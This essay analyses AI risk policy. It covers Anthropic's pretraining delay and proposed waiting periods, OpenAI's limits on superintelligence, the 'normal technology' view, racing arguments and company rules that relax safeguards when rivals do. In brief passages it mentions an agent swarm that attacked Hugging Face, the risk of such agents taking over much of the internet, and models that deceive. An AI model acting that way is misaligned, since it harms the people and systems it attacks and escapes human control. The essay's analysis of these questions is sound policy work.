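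The first half of this is correct, and it is a useful reply to anyone who quotes a probability of doom as if it were a property of the technology. Amodei himself said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which makes sense as a forecast of the choices people will make. But showing that the odds can change does not show how far they can fall. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely and never argues for it. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that it can't, but Mowshowitz sees no reason to be confident that he would notice.

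"Very small" is also vague. A risk of 1 in 100 would be very small compared with 25%, yet it is more than 3,000 times the limit attributed to Compton. Two people could support Amodei's aim but disagree by a factor of several thousand about how low the risk must be to meet it.

In September, he gave two reasons for asking companies to slow down now. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Second, he thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

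He thinks the 2023 pause "made little sense" because models then could barely deceive people or act on their own. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

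This is a strong argument about research, but the 2023 letter also asked for time to write shared safety rules and build institutions to enforce them, which did not depend on how capable the models were. Amodei now wants Congress to license testers, let officials block dangerous releases, and set a speed limit. If anyone had started on these measures in 2023, they might already exist.

### How much time pacing buys

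Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Avery Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend that wait substantially.

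A simple model, much cruder than Lifland's, shows what a waiting period does. Suppose each generation of AI would take unaided researchers 12 months to develop, and each new generation doubles research speed once people may use it. During the wait, researchers keep using the previous generation. The table gives the month in which each generation is finished.

| Generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
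|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 18.25 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 21.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 23.25 | 27 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 24.25 | 28.5 |

The 90-day wait delays the fifth generation by about five months, and the 14-day wait delays it by one. The delays add up because each late model delays the next. Without a wait, the time between generations would keep halving, and every later generation would arrive before month 24. The 90-day wait gives people three months to study each model before it starts improving the others, though progress still accelerates.

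Lifland's estimates come from a detailed forecasting model with very uncertain results. A 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week delay in pretraining would slow progress by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

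If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's best-known measures fall well short of his goal of a year or two. He could reply that the agency might lengthen the wait, and that the legislation has four other parts, including government power to block training. Lifland supports most of them, but doubts that officials can choose which models to block without making contested judgements, since nobody can measure the risk well. Lifland would prefer limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could check without judging whether a model was safe.

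Outsiders cannot check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. The blogger takes this as evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blogger also sees it as evidence that Anthropic presented the same fact as a commercial risk before its stock market listing and as leadership afterwards.

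The 14-day wait has a similar problem, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful for research. Amodei proposes to address such doubts with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly the access of employees. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz praises the idea but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

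### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI instead asks how capable AI should become compared with people. It warns that even a system designed to do what people want could be hard to control if it went far beyond their understanding. Its proposed limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

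That is the survival framing with a broader idea of ruin. Under this rule, a world in which nobody dies and wise machines look after everyone would still be an unacceptable loss if people could no longer change course. The rule is also a commitment about the final step. The same OpenAI post says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the rule leaves the company free to proceed until it nears a limit that nobody has yet set.

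OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Suppose a model predicts four words and gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

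One advantage of perplexity is that two companies can compute it on the same text and compare the results. But developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still build a more dangerous model, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants to use other evaluations. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model will behave well, so the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what the model does. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have improved.

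Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the constraints for now. After that, he says, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, which he calls "a very deep question". No probability estimate could answer it, because someone could be certain that a superintelligence would be kind and still not want to live under it.

### Managing it as an ordinary risk

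Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from the development of useful products and from slow changes in how hospitals, firms and governments work.

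Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms. A hospital that finds this out can change the tool or stop using it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to slow the spread of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm, before anyone gives AI much power.

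They therefore think of safety in terms of particular uses. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put most defences outside the model, in email filters and browsers. They want society to become resilient, meaning able to absorb failures and recover.

However, they do not think the chance of an AI catastrophe can be measured. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and they think the probabilities people quote for extinction have no sound basis. They recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and policies that would be useful no matter who turned out to be right. An engineer who wanted to compare the expected deaths per year from AI with HSE's limits could get figures from them for sepsis tools and self-driving cars, but not for superintelligence.

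Proponents of the survival framing will object that resilience is no use against a loss that allows no recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that measures meant to prevent such a loss carry their own dangers. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example, would give everyone the same weak point and leave fewer people able to study its faults. This is a fair objection to licensing but a weaker one to a waiting period that applies to every company.

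Events since 2025 have challenged one part of their argument. The slow spread of AI through hospitals does not restrain a company that uses its own models to build the next ones, since it can adopt them the day they are finished. Amodei says progress has sped up there. The attack on Hugging Face can be read either as an ordinary failure of containment, which better barriers would fix, or, as Amodei reads it, as a warning about what such agents would do with more ability. Both readings support building better barriers, but only his gives a reason to slow down while engineers build them.

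### Keeping going because delay is the danger

The United States government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, promised to remove regulations that held companies back, but it also included research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether frontier models could help with weapons. President Trump has kept to the theme of winning. He said in September 2026 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an anonymous article hostile to Amodei, quotes Trump dismissing the September essay with the words "whoever wins AI, wins".

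This position includes a survival argument, although it looks like a pure preference for benefits. A hostile power with far more capable AI might be able to dictate to everyone else permanently, leaving a country that had slowed down no second chance. The threat is to the nation rather than the species, as in much of what the Copenhagen School calls securitisation. Amodei accepts part of this argument. One of his three reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to keep the limits on chip exports to China.

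The argument for racing assumes both that a rival will not stop and that winning is better than losing. Grace pointed out that the second assumption is doubtful if the technology is likely to destroy whoever builds it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers lose control of the first superintelligence, whichever country builds it. Racing then affects who holds the technology only in the other 90% of cases. If racing raises the 10% to 20%, each country accepts an extra 1 in 10 chance of losing everything in return for better odds of coming first. That might make sense to someone who thinks defeat is almost as bad as extinction, but few governments have said they think so.

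China's government speaks more often of balance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation and said the world urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development with security. He also warned against AI becoming a game for a few countries and companies, a remark plainly aimed at Washington. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks, which Amodei welcomed. The agreement covers communication and does not slow AI development, but Lifland's plan would need something like it as a start.

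Nobody can infer China's intentions from such statements, because a government that was racing and one that sincerely wanted a balance might both propose an international organisation. Officials in Beijing who compared Trump's remarks with Amodei's essays would likewise have trouble telling whether the Americans meant to slow down.

### Caution that depends on rivals

Companies have written this uncertainty into their own rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and say publicly what it was doing. It would also have to judge that relaxing the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards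 more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pausing if it could not make a model safe enough, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

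A serious argument for such rules is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones build the most powerful systems, and the world may be more dangerous than if nobody had stopped. But each rule has an odd consequence when everyone follows it.

Anthropic's condition for pausing is a significant lead, which only the leading company can have, so every other company may continue without adequate safeguards. The leader's pause can last only until the others catch up, at which point no company has to pause. With a four-month lead, the leader would pause for less than four months while the rest of the industry continued. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition would seldom be met.

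OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the careless developer prevents a complete collapse of standards, but not a slow decline. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a rival at 4. OpenAI may drop to 5. If the rival has the same rule and a third company releases a dangerous system with safeguards of 2, the rival may drop to 3, and OpenAI may then drop to 4. The least careful company with a capable model sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise not to increase the overall risk meaningfully should slow this decline, but like other tests of marginal risk, it uses a baseline that can get worse with each step.

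Neither company has followed its own rule exactly. Anthropic delayed its training run in November without waiting for anyone else, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that holding back its Mythos model from February to June probably used up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", which it now gives as a reason for common standards. It also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals do the same. Companies have been willing to lose weeks or months for safety, but they will not promise in advance to lose more than that.

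### Why stop alone?

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position. He supposes, for illustration, that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, even for someone who is extremely worried.

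Continuing gives an 80% chance of success, compared with 60% for stopping, only if Anthropic is sure to be first. If it has a 1 in 3 chance of being first, continuing gives 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3, or about 67%. Competition may also make everyone hurry, and if Anthropic's presence in the race lowers every company's chance of success by 7 percentage points, the advantage disappears. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic more than makes up for it by showing other companies that responsible practices attract staff and customers.

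Every company can make the same calculation about itself. If three companies each believe that they have an 80% chance of success and that their rivals have a 60% chance, all three will race, although at most one of them can be right. If slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%, all three should prefer a law that makes them slow down to continuing the race. So Amodei is consistent when he asks for legislation and keeps developing AI in the meantime, whatever his critics say about his motives.

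Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The question is useful because it removes rivals from the argument. If Amodei answered yes, his dispute with Lifland would be only about what is achievable. If he answered no, he would have to argue that the benefits of AI, or his confidence in building it safely, justify accepting the remaining risk.

### Facts and framings

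Much of the dispute is about facts, so people who share a framing can still disagree widely. Amodei and Lifland both want the risk of catastrophe to be very small before anyone builds the most powerful systems. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks many years are needed and that using AI to speed up safety research will not change this. The American lead over China might allow a delay of a year but not of many years, which is the main reason Lifland thinks an agreement with China is necessary and Amodei gives it less attention.

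| Question of fact | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is disaster likely on the present course? | Slowing down is worth a high price | Ordinary regulation may be enough |
| Does delay make AI safer? | Waiting reduces the risk | Waiting only gives up benefits, unless the wait is permanent |
| Would rivals also slow down? | A joint pause is possible | Stopping alone may leave the work to less careful people |

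Evidence could in principle settle these questions, but almost no one can collect it. Bostrom, for example, had to assume an answer to the second question in his model of when to launch. The answer to the third is partly a matter of choice, since whether China would slow down may depend on whether the United States does.

Under the trade-off framing, policy should change as risk estimates change, while under the survival framing it may not matter whether a risk far above the limit is 2% or 20%. People also disagree about which losses count as ruin. OpenAI counts losing control of the future, the American president may count falling behind China, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the word hardly applies to any AI that people are likely to build soon.

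### The same probability, opposite policies

Suppose Ruth and Tom agree about every fact. Launching superintelligence today has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Ten years of research would cut that to 1%, and every company and country would agree to wait that long. A successful launch would save 20 million lives a year, roughly a third of current deaths.

Tom uses the trade-off framing and counts expected deaths among people alive today. Launching now carries a 2% risk of killing all 8 billion, or 160 million expected deaths. Waiting ten years lowers the risk to 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, but 200 million people die during the wait, for a total of 280 million, so he would launch now. Ruth uses the survival framing and will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, whatever the benefit. The risk is 200 times her limit today and would still be 100 times her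 limit after ten years, so she would not launch on either date.

More evidence might not settle their disagreement. If new research showed that the risk today was 5%, the expected deaths from launching would rise to 400 million, and Tom would join Ruth in waiting. But ten years later, with the risk at 1%, he would want to launch and she would still refuse. Tom would change his mind permanently if he also counted future generations. Ruth's wait has no fixed end and would lead to 20 million deaths a year, and she needs a reason for setting the acceptable risk at 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100.

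The case changes if a careless rival will launch next year, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, unless Ruth and Tom launch first. Tom still launches, because a 2% chance of killing 8 billion people means fewer expected deaths than a 10% chance. Ruth can no longer keep the risk below her limit by waiting. If she cares about survival, she should launch too, at 200 times the risk she said she would never accept, provided she knows what the rival will do.
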